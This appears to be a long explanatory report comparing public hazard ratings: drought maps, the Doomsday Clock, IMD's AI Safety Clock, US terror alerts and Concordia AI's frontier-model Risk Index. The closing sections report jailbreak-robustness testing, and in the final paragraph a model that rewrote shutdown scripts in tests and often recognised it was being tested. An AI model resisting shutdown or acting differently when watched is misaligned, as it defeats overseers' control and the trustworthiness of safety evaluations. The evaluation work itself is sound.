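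Ranks make very different places comparable but discard the amounts. An average year in Alamosa, in a dry Colorado valley, would be D4 in Fort Collins, a few hours' drive away, so the same level can mean very different amounts of water. Ranks also hide the problem that Australia ran into. A new record low of 6 inches at the Nebraska station would be D4, just like the 11.5 inches of 2012. The scale can never overflow, because any new record low is still D4, but it also can't show how much worse the new record is.

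### How one author weighs the evidence each week

The Drought Monitor uses dozens of indicators, including rainfall, streamflow, soil moisture, snowpack, reservoir levels, groundwater and satellite images of vegetation. Where possible, the data come as percentiles, so the Monitor's authors can overlay the maps and see which drought level most of them indicate. They call this "convergence of evidence".

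One author draws each U.S. Drought Monitor map, and authors take turns, usually for a couple of weeks. USDA's *Making the U.S. Drought Monitor* describes the weekly schedule. On Monday the author starts from the previous map and a predecessor's notes. Data must arrive by 8 a.m. Eastern time on Tuesday to count. Between Monday and Wednesday the author normally sends three or four drafts to more than 450 local experts, who compare them with what they see in their own areas. The author makes the final decision on Wednesday afternoon, and the map comes out on Thursday at 8:30 a.m.

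The indicators often conflict. In *The Making of a Drought Map*, an article from NOAA's environmental data centre (NCEI), Richard Heim describes two cases from 2020. The Ohio Valley had been very dry for a month or two after a very wet year, and in New Mexico, rain came and went during a long drought. Heim chose to show the long-term conditions for New Mexico. No formula settles such cases, and the official guide lets the map's author decide which indicators matter most for a given place and season.

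In spring 2026, a volunteer in Hayden, Colorado, reported that conditions were wetter than normal, but the map had the town in severe drought (D2). The report was accurate about recent weather, since both April and May had been wet. But the winter had been the warmest and driest on record, the nearby mountains had very little snow, and in late May the Yampa River, which supplies most of the area's irrigation, was running very low. In the western states, snowpack matters more for the water supply than a few weeks of rain. The Colorado Climate Center uses the case to show that the map can be right about the water available to fields downstream even when it seems wrong to someone looking at their own garden.

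More than 20,000 volunteers measure rain in a network called CoCoRaHS, and anyone can file a report on local conditions, with photographs. The people who set the levels read these reports every week but do not change an area's level based on them alone. This is a sensible precaution, because some people who file reports stand to gain from a higher level.

### When a level is worth money

Many ranchers get federal aid when their county reaches a certain drought level. The main scheme, the Livestock Forage Disaster Program, compensates them for lost grazing. It paid out more than $12 billion (in 2022 dollars) between 2008 and 2022, according to the USDA Economic Research Service.

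The triggers are precise. U.S. Drought Monitor's *Drought Monitor Triggers* lists six of them, all for a county's level during the grazing season.

| Drought level | Monthly payments |
|---|---|
| D2 for at least 4 weeks | 1 |
| D2 for at least 7 weeks out of 8 | 2 |
| D3 at any time | 3 |
| D3 for at least 4 weeks | 4 |
| D4 at any time | 4 |
| D4 for at least 4 weeks | 5 |

U.S. Drought Monitor's *Payments* explains that one monthly payment is 60% of a month's feed cost, calculated from either the herd or the land, whichever gives less. If that cost is $10,000, each payment is $6,000. A rancher whose county spends three weeks at D2 (severe drought) gets nothing. Six months at D2 bring $12,000, while a D3 rating on a single Thursday's map brings $18,000.

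Until 2026, D2 triggered payments only after a county had been at that level for eight weeks in a row. A 2025 law cut this to four weeks and added the second payment, and USDA's *Supplemental Disaster Assistance Programs, Marketing Assistance Loans, and Sugar Provisions* (2026) put the change into effect for the 2026 season. USDA expects the changes to the forage programme to cost about $343 million a year. Congress made aid more generous without changing how the drought levels are defined.

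Other people have tried to get the levels themselves changed. Heim recalls that the authors have been "bombarded with emails and phone calls" from farmers and ranchers who wanted a D3 rating. Some called their representatives in Congress, who then called the scientists. Heim says the authors have to put "force fields" around themselves to keep out harassment and political influence. This is good evidence that the authors face pressure, but not that the pressure changes the ratings. Heim insists that it doesn't, though any of the map's authors would be expected to say so.

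Outside critics disagree about whether the U.S. Drought Monitor overstates or understates drought. *Study Finds U.S. Drought Monitor Has Overstated Drought Conditions in California*, from the think tank California Policy Center, argues that the map has exaggerated drought in the state for 25 years and suggests that the judgement used in making it may be biased. CLIMAS, a climate programme for the south-western states, heard the opposite complaint from ranchers. Its *Experiences with Drought and the Livestock Forage Disaster Program in Arizona* (2025) reports from interviews that official levels often differed from what ranchers experienced, and that some losses went uncompensated as a result. Ranchers have an obvious interest in saying so, but CLIMAS's *USDA Livestock Forage Disaster Program and Ranching in the Southwest U.S* (2025) offers a technical explanation, that the levels do not match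 the timescales of weather on which the region's grass depends.

One way to test whether ranchers had swayed the authors would be to check whether counties move from D2 to D3 more readily than the indicators justify, and whether this happens mostly during the grazing season and in places with large herds. This would be a better test than checking whether high levels occur too often, because a real drought or an outdated baseline could have the same effect. No published study seems to have run this test.

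Aid that isn't tied to a rating also has problems. The Washington Post's *No Drought Required For Federal Drought Aid* (2006) investigated an earlier livestock scheme in which routine storms had sometimes triggered millions of dollars in payments. One recipient who had lost nothing got a cheque for $40,000. A public map with published bands and hundreds of reviewers is harder to abuse. A later section covers how an AI rating could withstand similar pressure.

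### What counts as normal in a changing climate

A percentile compares conditions with those of the past, so "once in 50 years" is a useful description only to the extent that the next 50 years resemble the last 50.

This breaks down quickly when the climate changes. Suppose a town's yearly rainfall follows a bell curve with a mean of 24 inches and a standard deviation of 5. The cut-off for D4, the driest 2% of years, is then about 13.7 inches. If the mean falls by a twelfth, to 22 inches, with the same spread, severe droughts become roughly twice as common under the old cut-offs, and the rarest level increases most in proportion. Years at D4 go from 2% to 4.9%, those at D3 or worse from 5% to 10.7%, and those at D2 or worse from 10% to 18.9%.

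Something like this has happened in the western United States. A 2024 Dartmouth College study compared the map with its own guidelines for the years 2000 to 2022. NIDIS, the federal drought information system, funded the study and summarises it in *Emerging Climate Trends Make Monitoring Drought More Complex* (2024). The study found that the levels did follow real dryness, but that some places in the West had spent up to 18% of the period (about four years) in D4, while the guidelines imply 2% (about five and a half months).

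Twenty-three years is a short time to measure how often a once-in-50-years drought occurs, and a single four-year drought would be enough to produce the 18% figure. The period also coincides with what scientists consider the region's worst megadrought in 1,200 years. The researchers attribute the excess to both climate change and natural variation, but the map's data don't show how much each contributed.

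One possible remedy is to compare current conditions only with recent decades. NIDIS's *Period of Reference and Normals in Drought Assessment* (2023) reviews the arguments for and against this. Using the full record overstates drought in places that are getting drier and understates it in places that are getting wetter. A 30-year window is closer to the conditions that farmers face. But 30 years contain very few extreme droughts, so there is almost no data for defining the rarest levels, and the choice of window can distort the result. For example, the years 1970 to 1999 were unusually wet in the West, so the decade after 2000 looks exceptionally dry by comparison, although its soils were about as moist as in the 1930s and 1950s. NIDIS concludes that the right period depends on what the assessment is for.

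Experts also disagree about the Drought Monitor's purpose. In *The U.S. Drought Monitor is a critical tool for the arid West* (Smith 2024, Los Angeles Times), Jason Smerdon, a researcher on the 2024 study, argues that an area that is going to be dark red all the time needs long-term planning for less water, not short-term relief. Mark Svoboda, who co-founded the Drought Monitor, replies that it was only meant to show current drought, and that nobody yet knows whether the West will return to a wetter period, as it has after earlier long droughts. Redefining normal too soon would mean treating a drought as the climate.

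Both fixed and updated baselines can make a drought map misleading as the climate dries. With a fixed baseline, the map eventually stays red, and readers can no longer distinguish a bad year from an ordinary one. If the baseline is updated to include recent dry years, the map can look reassuring even as reservoirs empty. The Colorado Climate Center notes that dryness that 30 years ago counted as D3 might be only D1 or D2 today.

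Smith mentions the idea of a "super-exceptional" level above D4, similar to the one Australia added to its fire scale in 2009. It would help distinguish the worst droughts but leave the baseline unchanged. Tying aid to the ratings gives people a reason to care about them, but it also makes them difficult to fix, because every change would affect aid. Svoboda points out that if the definition of normal changed, the relief policies tied to it would have to change as well. Ranchers in a drying county would lose payments because of a statistical correction, even though the drought was just as severe.

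The National Academies' *U.S. Needs New Drought Assessment Framework as Droughts Become More Severe* (2026) accompanies a consensus report on how the country should assess drought in future. In October 2026, NIDIS (2026) and the National Weather Service released new drought outlooks, which give probabilities for the months ahead. The outlooks are separate from the Drought Monitor, so its map of current conditions does not also have to serve as a forecast.

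### Why frontier AI has no past to rank against

Drought experts have a century of rainfall records, in which dry and wet years alternate around a slowly moving average, but AI capabilities have mostly risen. If testers gave the best available model the same cyberattack test every quarter for two years, the scores might be 10, 14, 19, 27, 35, 48, 60 and 71. Each score is the highest so far, so a percentile scale would have given the top level every time, including at the start, when the models could do very little.

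A shorter baseline wouldn't help, because 71 is also the highest of the last four scores and of the last two. The choice of baseline changes how often a drought map is red, but it makes no difference for a series like this one.

Raters could remove the trend and rank the size of each increase instead. Some drought researchers similarly adjust their indices for a changing climate. The increases in the example are 4, 5, 8, 8, 13, 12 and 11 points. The last increase is smaller than the two before it, so the rating would have fallen even though the models were more capable than ever. Such a rating could be a useful measure of the pace of progress, but it would be a poor guide to danger.

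Deployment has no stable history either, since most of the AI systems people used at the start of 2026 did not exist four years earlier. The tests change too. Once every new model passes a test, it is no longer informative, so evaluators replace it with a harder one.

That leaves fixed thresholds, like those used for fire danger. A level could begin where a novice with a model can do something that previously took an expert, or where defenders can no longer keep up, much as a fire category begins where crews have to change tactics. The capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies already have this form. Fire agencies could set their thresholds by watching many fires, but AI raters would have to rely mainly on tests and simulated attacks. They would also have to avoid setting the top of the scale at the worst case so far, as McArthur did. In the example above, if a rater had set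 100 at the best score after the first year, scores would have passed 100 one quarter later and reached 263 by the end of the second year.

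## Why are the Doomsday Clock, the AI Safety Clock and colour-coded terror alerts criticised?

Critics have attacked three public danger scales whose ratings don't correspond to definite conditions that anyone can check. By contrast, a fire danger index of 100 corresponds to definite combinations of heat, wind and dryness, and anyone with the formula can check it. The Doomsday Clock shows how near humanity supposedly is to catastrophe, in minutes and seconds to midnight. The AI Safety Clock applies the same idea to AI. The US Homeland Security Advisory System used five colours to rate the threat of terrorism from 2002 to 2011. None of these three scales predicts a dated event, so an AI rating that avoids prediction could still have the same problems.

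### Who sets the Doomsday Clock?

Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and other scientists founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945 to inform the public about nuclear weapons. The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew a clock at seven minutes to midnight for its first magazine cover in 1947. Langsdorf wanted to convey the scientists' sense of urgency but chose that time because it "suited my eye" (quoted in Sepasspour, 2024, *The Doomsday Clock is still at 90 seconds to midnight*).

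The Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, then set the clock alone, after talking to advisers. He first moved the hand in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. After Rabinowitch died in 1973, a board of nuclear, climate and technology experts took over, and it meets twice a year, according to Transcend. It also consults a group of sponsors that now includes eight Nobel laureates. The board has no formula, and Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, said in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that the time doesn't come from feeding data into computers.

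| Year | Time to midnight | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | First appearance |
| 1962 | 7 minutes | Cuban missile crisis |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | The year after the crisis |
| 1984 | 3 minutes | Renewed tension in the Cold War |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War, the furthest setting so far |
| 2015 | 3 minutes | Climate change and new nuclear weapons programmes |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | War in Ukraine |
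| 2026 | 85 seconds | The closest setting so far |

ITWeb (2026) reports that the Doomsday Clock has moved back eight times and forward 18 times. The clock recently switched from minutes to seconds. Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight* (2026) says the change was meant to reflect rapid changes in the world, though the clock also had few minutes left before midnight.

### What the critics object to

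Nobody has defined what a minute on the Doomsday Clock stands for. Anders Sandberg, who studies threats to humanity's survival and is fairly sympathetic to the clock, writes in *Doomsday Clock moves closer to midnight* (2015) that it measures only how urgent the situation feels to the people who set it, not time, probability or distance. A setting of 85 seconds is 12 times as close to midnight as the 17 minutes of 1991, but that doesn't mean catastrophe is 12 times as likely or 12 times as near.

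The New Statesman complained in 2023 that a clock that has never shown more than 17 minutes to midnight is like a scale from 1 to 100 that never drops below 99. This is about right if the full scale is a day, because 17 minutes is 1.2% of 24 hours. If the full scale is an hour, the clock has used more than a quarter of it. Either reading is possible because the scale has no defined starting point. Some people also read the clock as a countdown. The University of Chicago's *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) describes it as the time humanity has left to avert a catastrophe.

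The clock also combines very different dangers. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) lists nuclear arsenals, climate change, AI-designed pathogens, disinformation and the rise of autocracies among the board's reasons. It also lists "mirror life", synthetic bacteria built from mirror images of natural molecules, which might spread through ecosystems unchecked. Oxford Martin School's *Climate change has kept the Doomsday Clock ticking* objects that these dangers don't all lead to the same outcome. Nuclear war could kill millions or even billions of people without causing human extinction.

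Sandberg adds that different dangers call for different kinds of measurement. Astronomers who found an asteroid on course for Earth could start a literal countdown. For earthquakes and natural pandemics, a probability makes more sense. Dangers that depend on human decisions are even harder to measure, partly because warnings change what people do.

Dangers can also move in opposite directions. In *Daniel Holz on X-Risk and the Doomsday Clock* (Frazier, Holz and Patja, 2024), Holz, who chairs the board, finds it encouraging that people are discussing AI risk and trying to control it, but sees almost nothing encouraging about nuclear risk. The clock can show only the net result. The Bulletin publishes an explanation for each field, so readers can learn what worried the board, but not how many seconds each concern accounted for.

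A third complaint is that nothing could show a setting to be wrong. When the Bulletin moved the clock to three minutes to midnight in 2015, a journalist pointed out that it had been moving the hands for 68 years without the world ending, and asked why anyone should believe it this time. Sandberg replies that years without nuclear war are evidence about the risk, and uses them to estimate the yearly chance of nuclear war at 1.4%, with a 95% interval from 0.036% to 5.1%.

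The standard way to get these figures is to start in 1945 with no idea of the yearly chance and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After n years without a nuclear war, the average estimate is

1 / (n + 2)

so 70 quiet years give 1/72, or 1.4%. Sandberg doesn't put much trust in this, because at least one of the assumptions is probably wrong, and would rather call the nuclear risk "unacceptably high" than give a precise number. But quiet years can at least count against a probability. If somebody had claimed throughout that the chance was 10% a year, 70 quiet years in a row would have had a probability of about 1 in 1,600. "Three minutes to midnight" doesn't imply any particular number of quiet years, so no run of them can count against it.

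Mediaite's *Stop Taking the 'Doomsday Clock' Seriously* argues that the settings are arbitrary, citing the Cuban missile crisis. The clock stood at seven minutes to midnight during the most dangerous standoff in history, and at twelve the following year, when relations had hardly thawed. The criticism of the twelve-minute setting is a bit unfair, because in August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, which was a reasonable ground for moving the hand back. The criticism of the seven-minute setting is harder to answer. The clock did not move during the 13 days of the acute crisis, whereas an avalanche service can change its level overnight. This slowness also makes old and new settings hard to compare. Holz believes that nuclear risk is now at least comparable with the risk during the crisis, which may be true, but the difference between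 seven minutes and 85 seconds is not evidence for it.

The Doomsday Clock's setting also gives people little guidance on what to do. The New Statesman argues that 90 seconds to midnight suggests it is already too late, and that hope mobilises people at least as well as fear. In 2026 the Bulletin called on the United States and Russia to resume talks about their arsenals, on governments to prevent the creation of mirror life, and on the major powers to discuss the use of AI in nuclear command. These recommendations are specific, but they would make just as much sense if the Clock stood at ten minutes to midnight. Almost all of them are for governments, and the only one for citizens is to insist that their leaders act.

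Conservative critics also accuse the Doomsday Clock's board of political bias. Heritage Foundation's *Why the Doomsday Clock Is Wrong* (2020) argues that the board interprets events from a liberal viewpoint, which pushes the clock forward, and treats the United States as the main source of instability. The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* makes the same accusation about the 2026 setting. Both sources are themselves partisan, and in its 2026 statement the board blames Russia and China as well as the United States. Still, the board has no published rule for converting events into seconds, so it can't show that experts with different politics would have set the clock to the same time.

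### "Not in the business of forecasting"

In 2015, members of the Bulletin's panel replied to the journalist that their job was to warn the world about its situation. The 2026 statement similarly describes the clock as imagery that conveys threats to humanity, and it ends with a call to leaders and citizens to change course. The Bulletin also stresses that the hands can move back if governments cooperate.

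Sepasspour, writing from outside the Bulletin, goes further than most defenders of the Doomsday Clock. He accepts the usual criticisms, including that the settings are subjective and imprecise, but thinks they miss the point because the clock is a metaphor, or "a vibe". To assess risk, he recommends formal national assessments, which rank threats on a quantitative scale and lead to response plans.

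Other defenders claim more for the clock. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who then directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, accepted that there is little data on unprecedented events, but saw value in the clock because its updates draw on solid scientific and geopolitical analysis. The Oxford Martin School article defends only the direction in which the clock moves. It is much easier to tell that a risk has grown than to estimate its size, and a clock can show growth from an arbitrary starting point. This argument works well for a single danger, but is less convincing when a clock combines several, since some may be growing while others shrink.

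The reply that the clock is a metaphor mostly works as a defence of it as a symbol. Even The Dispatch's *Threat Level Midnight Forever*, which finds nothing particularly scientific about the clock, calls it an amazingly successful publicity stunt. But the reply doesn't help anyone who wants to use the clock as a rating, and the Bulletin sometimes encourages that use. Its 2026 statement also calls the clock a "universally recognized indicator" of the world's vulnerability.

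### The AI Safety Clock

IMD, a business school in Lausanne, Switzerland, launched its AI Safety Clock in September 2024. Midnight is the point at which "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence" becomes dangerous to humanity. IMD uses this term for highly capable AI systems that act without human oversight and could cause significant harm.

IMD's *AI Safety Clock* describes the clock's three main factors. Sophistication is how well AI can reason and solve problems. Autonomy is how far it can act without human input. Execution is its ability to affect the physical world, for example through robots, power grids or weapons. IMD argues that these factors reinforce one another. A system that can find a weakness in financial markets is more dangerous if it can also exploit it without human input, but even a sophisticated and autonomous system poses limited risk if it can't carry out its plans.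 The clock also takes laws and company safety policies into account.

| Date | Minutes to midnight | Some of the developments IMD cited |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | Rapid progress in language models, early AI agents, little physical reach |
| December 2024 | 26 | Better agents, stronger Chinese models, ties with the defence industry |
| February 2025 | 24 | Cheap open models such as DeepSeek, looser US regulation |
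| September 2025 | 20 | GPT-5, company-wide use of agents, growing military use |
| March 2026 | 18 | Four major models in 25 days, agents in mainstream products, pressure on companies to drop military safeguards |

IMD (2025) lists the first four settings, and IMD (2026) lists the fifth. IMD's website still showed 18 minutes to midnight in September 2026, and IMD seems not to have changed the setting between then and early December. The current setting therefore predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November.

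The AI Safety Clock's inputs are close to the conditions that a hazard rating for AI would use. Its sophistication input is much like capability level, its autonomy and execution inputs overlap with deployment breadth, and regulation affects the safeguard gap. IMD also says the clock is not a forecast, and compares predicting uncontrolled AI to betting on a lottery that may not have a ticket. The clock has still not been a success, so choosing conditions over predictions is not enough.

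The problem with the AI Safety Clock is how IMD converts conditions into minutes. IMD says it monitors more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds and combines the data with experts' judgements. Its argument for using several experts who work independently is sound. But the dashboard is proprietary, and IMD does not appear to have published scores for the three factors, the weights it gives them or the experts' individual assessments. Its review of the clock's first year describes each factor in words. IMD includes cheap open models and deregulation among its reasons for moving the clock two minutes in February 2025, and GPT-5, humanoid robots and military AI among its reasons for moving it four minutes that September, but it does not explain why the second move was twice as large.

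It is also unclear which events affect the AI Safety Clock's time. IMD's article on the March 2026 move also covers job cuts at the payments company Block and chip sales to Saudi Arabia. Both are important AI news, but they are at most loosely connected to AI escaping human control, and IMD doesn't state whether they affected the time.

The length of the scale is uncertain too. In an article for TIME, the clock's creator, Michael Wade, wrote that 29 minutes to midnight meant the world was "about halfway there". That is correct if the scale is an hour long, but IMD also writes the setting as 23:31, when 98% of the day has gone. InfoKomputer, an Indonesian magazine, reports that Wade distinguished four phases of risk (low, medium, high and critical), and at the launch IMD (2024) described the world as moving from medium to high. If each phase were a quarter of an hour, the high phase would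 begin at 30 minutes to midnight, which fits that description, and the critical phase would begin at 15. This is a guess, because IMD seems not to have published the boundaries, which would be more useful to readers than the minutes.

IMD's choice of a clock also encourages readers to work out a date, because clocks ordinarily show when something will happen. The AI Safety Clock moved 11 minutes closer to midnight in its first 18 months, and at that pace it would reach midnight in about September 2028, though IMD makes no such prediction.

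Every move of the AI Safety Clock so far has been towards midnight. According to IMD's *AI on the brink* (2024), meaningful guardrails move the clock back. The European Union's AI Act had already helped to do so, according to the article, while California's veto of an AI safety bill had moved the clock closer to midnight. But the clock had had only one setting when the article appeared, so any such effects must have been included in the calculation behind the 29 minutes. Any effect of the EU starting to enforce the act, which IMD noted in March 2026, must likewise be included in that month's two-minute move. Perhaps the clock would have moved four minutes without enforcement. Unless the calculation is published, lawmakers can't find out how far a law moved the clock or how far another would move it.

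IMD expects the AI Safety Clock's next move to depend on whether certain "thresholds" are crossed, such as fully autonomous agents working continuously across organisations with minimal oversight. This is a step towards defined levels, but IMD hasn't quantified "minimal" or committed to a particular clock setting if the threshold is crossed.

Gizmodo's *For the Love of God, Stop Making Inscrutable Doomsday Clocks* attacked IMD's AI Safety Clock soon after its launch. It argued that the Bulletin's clock at least has a large body of published research behind it, while IMD's has none of its own and depends on money from TONOMUS, part of a Saudi state-backed development project. It also dismissed fear of advanced AI as hype about "word calculators". That last argument has become less convincing, and the source of the money doesn't show that any setting of the clock is wrong. But "inscrutable"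 is fair, because outsiders can't reproduce any of its moves.

### Five colours, two of them never used

On paper, the Homeland Security Advisory System looked a lot like the avalanche danger scale. A presidential directive created it in March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September. Its five levels were green for a low risk of attack, blue for guarded, yellow for elevated, orange for high and red for severe (OODA Loop, 2003). Officials chose the level using information from the CIA, the FBI and other agencies. The system was meant to prompt protective measures that would "reduce the likelihood or impact of an attack" (Department of Homeland Security, 2009).

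The first official criticism of the US colour-coded terror alerts came in August 2003, when the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, found them too vague and faulted them for not telling people which protective measures to take. According to *Homeland Security Advisory System*, an encyclopedia article, the government listed its own actions for each level, such as putting more police at landmarks, but did not always make them public.

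The national level never dropped to green or blue in the nine years of the colour-coded terror alert system. This may be partly because officials would have faced severe blame for lowering the level shortly before an attack, but no penalty for keeping it at yellow for another month. Because the level was always "elevated" or higher, the public had no way of knowing what normal was.

In 2009 Janet Napolitano, the Homeland Security secretary, ordered a task force to review the colour-coded alert system. Its report, which Security Debrief reproduces in part, found that the public was at best indifferent to the system, and that at worst there was "a disturbing lack of public confidence". The task force still saw "enduring merit" in having an advisory system and wanted three levels with clearer definitions, according to *Report Recommends Simpler Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009). Its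 members were evenly split over whether to keep the colours. They also recommended making "guarded" the normal state, as Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow* reports. This would have made a rise above the normal level meaningful again, although it would not have given the public more information about the threat.

The task force also distinguished two audiences, the public and institutions. This probably explains some of the difference between its approval of the idea and the public's indifference. A police force can make good use of a single word if it has a plan for each level. Most households don't have one. Security expert Bruce Schneier, as quoted in Schneier (2009), in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, considers an alert ineffective if it creates a vague dread and gives people nothing to do in response. He compares the result to Californians' attitude to earthquakes,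 which combines short-term fear with long-term apathy. (A later section covers the research on warning fatigue.)

The same 2009 report on the task force also mentions complaints that the alert system had become a political tool. Outsiders couldn't check this because the evidence for a change of colour was secret. The department had a better reason for secrecy than IMD has. Publishing the intelligence could have exposed its sources and helped attackers, who can change their plans in response to an alert, whereas a warning has no effect on snow. Some evidence about frontier AI, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards, would raise a similar problem.

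In November 2010 reports circulated that the department intended to drop the colours, and Carafano and Zuckerman wrote in *The Current Threat Level* (2010) that many people hailed this as long overdue. In April 2011 the department replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which issues dated bulletins and alerts with an expiry date. Warnings could also be aimed at particular groups and explain why they were at risk, which the colours had not done. In September 2012, for example, the department and the FBI warned religious organisations that unrest in Egypt and Libya might lead to violence in the United States (Zuckerman, *National Terrorism Threat Level*, 2012).

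### What separates them from the natural-hazard ratings

The differences are mostly in five features, though the three scales don't lack all of them to the same degree.

| | Avalanche and fire ratings | Doomsday Clock | AI Safety Clock | US terror alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined levels | Each level describes the snow or the fire | None | Four phases, with no known boundaries | Five labels with vague meanings |
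| Published inputs | Mostly, with a formula or look-up table | Reasons in prose, no rule | Factors, but no scores or weights | Mostly secret |
| Movement | Up and down, sometimes overnight | Eight moves back, 18 forward | Only forward so far | Never below yellow |
| Place and period | A region or district, usually for a day | The whole world, until the next setting | The whole world, with no fixed schedule | The country or one sector, with no end date |
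| Advice | Different at each level | The same whatever the time | General calls for regulation | Few specific measures |

The definitions probably matter most, because the other features depend on them. Published avalanche measurements can be evidence against a level 4 rating only because the scale describes level 4 conditions. Advice also depends on definitions. Australian fire agencies can tell people to leave at "catastrophic" because that level starts at a defined kind of fire behaviour. The Bulletin would have to decide how 85 and 90 seconds differ before it could give separate advice for each.

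Whether a rating moves both up and down is a less reliable test. The Doomsday Clock has moved both ways and is still hard to interpret, while an AI rating might rise for years because models keep getting more capable. A rating can stay high for years and still be sound, as a drought map can during a long drought. The public needs to know which change in conditions would lower the level. The public never learned this from the US terror alerts, and IMD names guardrails for its AI Safety Clock but doesn't say how many minutes they would move it back.

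Place is the hardest feature for an AI rating to copy, because a model on the internet is available almost everywhere. A rating could instead distinguish between sectors, as the terror alerts did to some extent. On 2 November 2010, the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) listed the national level as elevated (yellow) and the level for airlines as high (orange). An AI rating could give hospitals or power companies a different level from the general public, provided that it came with an explanation of what the difference meant.

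## What do existing AI risk dashboards and company risk levels measure?

Several organisations already test frontier models for dangerous abilities and publish the results, and some of the largest developers assign risk levels to their own models. Most of this work is easier to check than the AI Safety Clock because it relies on test scores with a stated method. Some organisations rate models, some grade companies and some count past harms. None combines capability level, deployment breadth and the safeguard gap in one regularly updated public level.

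### Concordia's Risk Index

The closest thing to a hazard rating is the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, run by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It rated the models on four kinds of risk: cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts outside human control.

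In each field, Concordia gives a model two scores. The Capability Score comes from tests of what the model can do, such as exploiting a software flaw or finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol. The Safety Score comes from tests of how the model behaves, such as how often it refuses harmful requests and whether it still refuses when the user tries a jailbreak (a trick for getting past safeguards). The Risk Index combines the two, rising with capability and falling with safety.

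A simple formula with this property, for scores out of 100, is

risk = capability × (1 − safety / 100)

This formula is only an illustration, and Concordia's own equation may weight the scores differently. It gives a risk of 8 for a model with a capability score of 80 and a safety score of 90, and a risk of 30 for a weaker model with a capability score of 50 and a safety score of 40. The weaker model's risk is nearly four times as high because it is much more likely to help with an attack.

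Concordia's results show a similar pattern. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in all four fields, although they were among the most capable. Indices rose sharply for xAI's Grok models in loss of control and for Tencent's Hunyuan models in biology. DeepSeek's models became riskier in the three misuse fields and then less risky again.

The report also compared reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, with models that answer directly. The reasoning models were far more capable than the others but about equally safe. If more capable models need more protection, the reasoning models had a larger gap between the safeguards they needed and those they had.

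Concordia's best-known figures are the increases in the highest Risk Index over one year:

| Field | Increase in the highest index |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 31% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |
| Loss of control | 50% |

These figures track the highest index that any model has reached so far, which can't fall even if a developer withdraws the riskiest model or fixes its safeguards. An avalanche service would have the same problem if it published only the worst day of the winter so far. The percentages also don't show how much more harm to expect. An index that goes from 30 to 45 has risen by 50%, but nobody has shown that a model at 45 causes 50% more harm than one at 30.

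The individual test scores are easier to interpret. In one year, the best score on a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities rose from 55.4 to 91.7, which leaves little room to measure further progress. The best score on a set of hacking-competition exercises rose from 25 to 40 over the same period. Four models did better than human experts at troubleshooting biology laboratory protocols. Safeguards were often poor. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than four-fifths of the questions, and 35% refused fewer than one-fifth.

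Concordia AI published its report for the first quarter of 2026 on 29 May. According to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, the report found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. A single overall index could have hidden this difference by combining the two.

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In August it reported that several models had crossed a key threshold and that risk indices had risen "severalfold", a much bigger change than the 17% to 50% in the first report. This could mean that models became dangerous much faster, but a new version of an index can also change the numbers by itself, as Australia's redefinition of "extreme" fire danger did. The best way to distinguish the two explanations is to score the old models again with the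 new version.

### How much depends on the way a model is deployed

The Risk Index leaves out how many people use a model. A model with 5,000 users and one with 500 million could have the same index, even though far more people could misuse the second. The index also doesn't show how many users have connected the model to their email, their bank account or a company's servers.

A model's protection also depends on who runs it. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) tested one model with and without guardrails, the extra protections placed around a model. It covered the platform's four fields and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek commissioned the work, but the two sides agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

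In all five, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best proprietary models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For example, it could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Its safeguards were weaker, and its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to its responses. Guardrails raised its robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

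The effect on a rating could be large. Suppose a model has a capability of 60 and a safety score of 90 in ordinary use. The simple formula above gives a risk of 6. If a determined attacker lowers the safety score by 50 points, the risk rises to 36, and if guardrails restore 30 of those points, it falls to 18. For an open-weight model, 36 is probably the most relevant figure, because an attacker can download the model and run it without the guardrails. European avalanche forecasters similarly use the largest avalanche that people should be prepared for. Concordia AI also concludes that a model with lower dangerous capabilities does not necessarily pose a lower risk once deployed.

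Some behaviour is harder to score. In tests, the DeepSeek model rewrote scripts meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. But Concordia also found frequent signs that the model identified this kind of test as a test, and advises caution in interpreting the results. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, or it may treat the test as a puzzle and behave worse.

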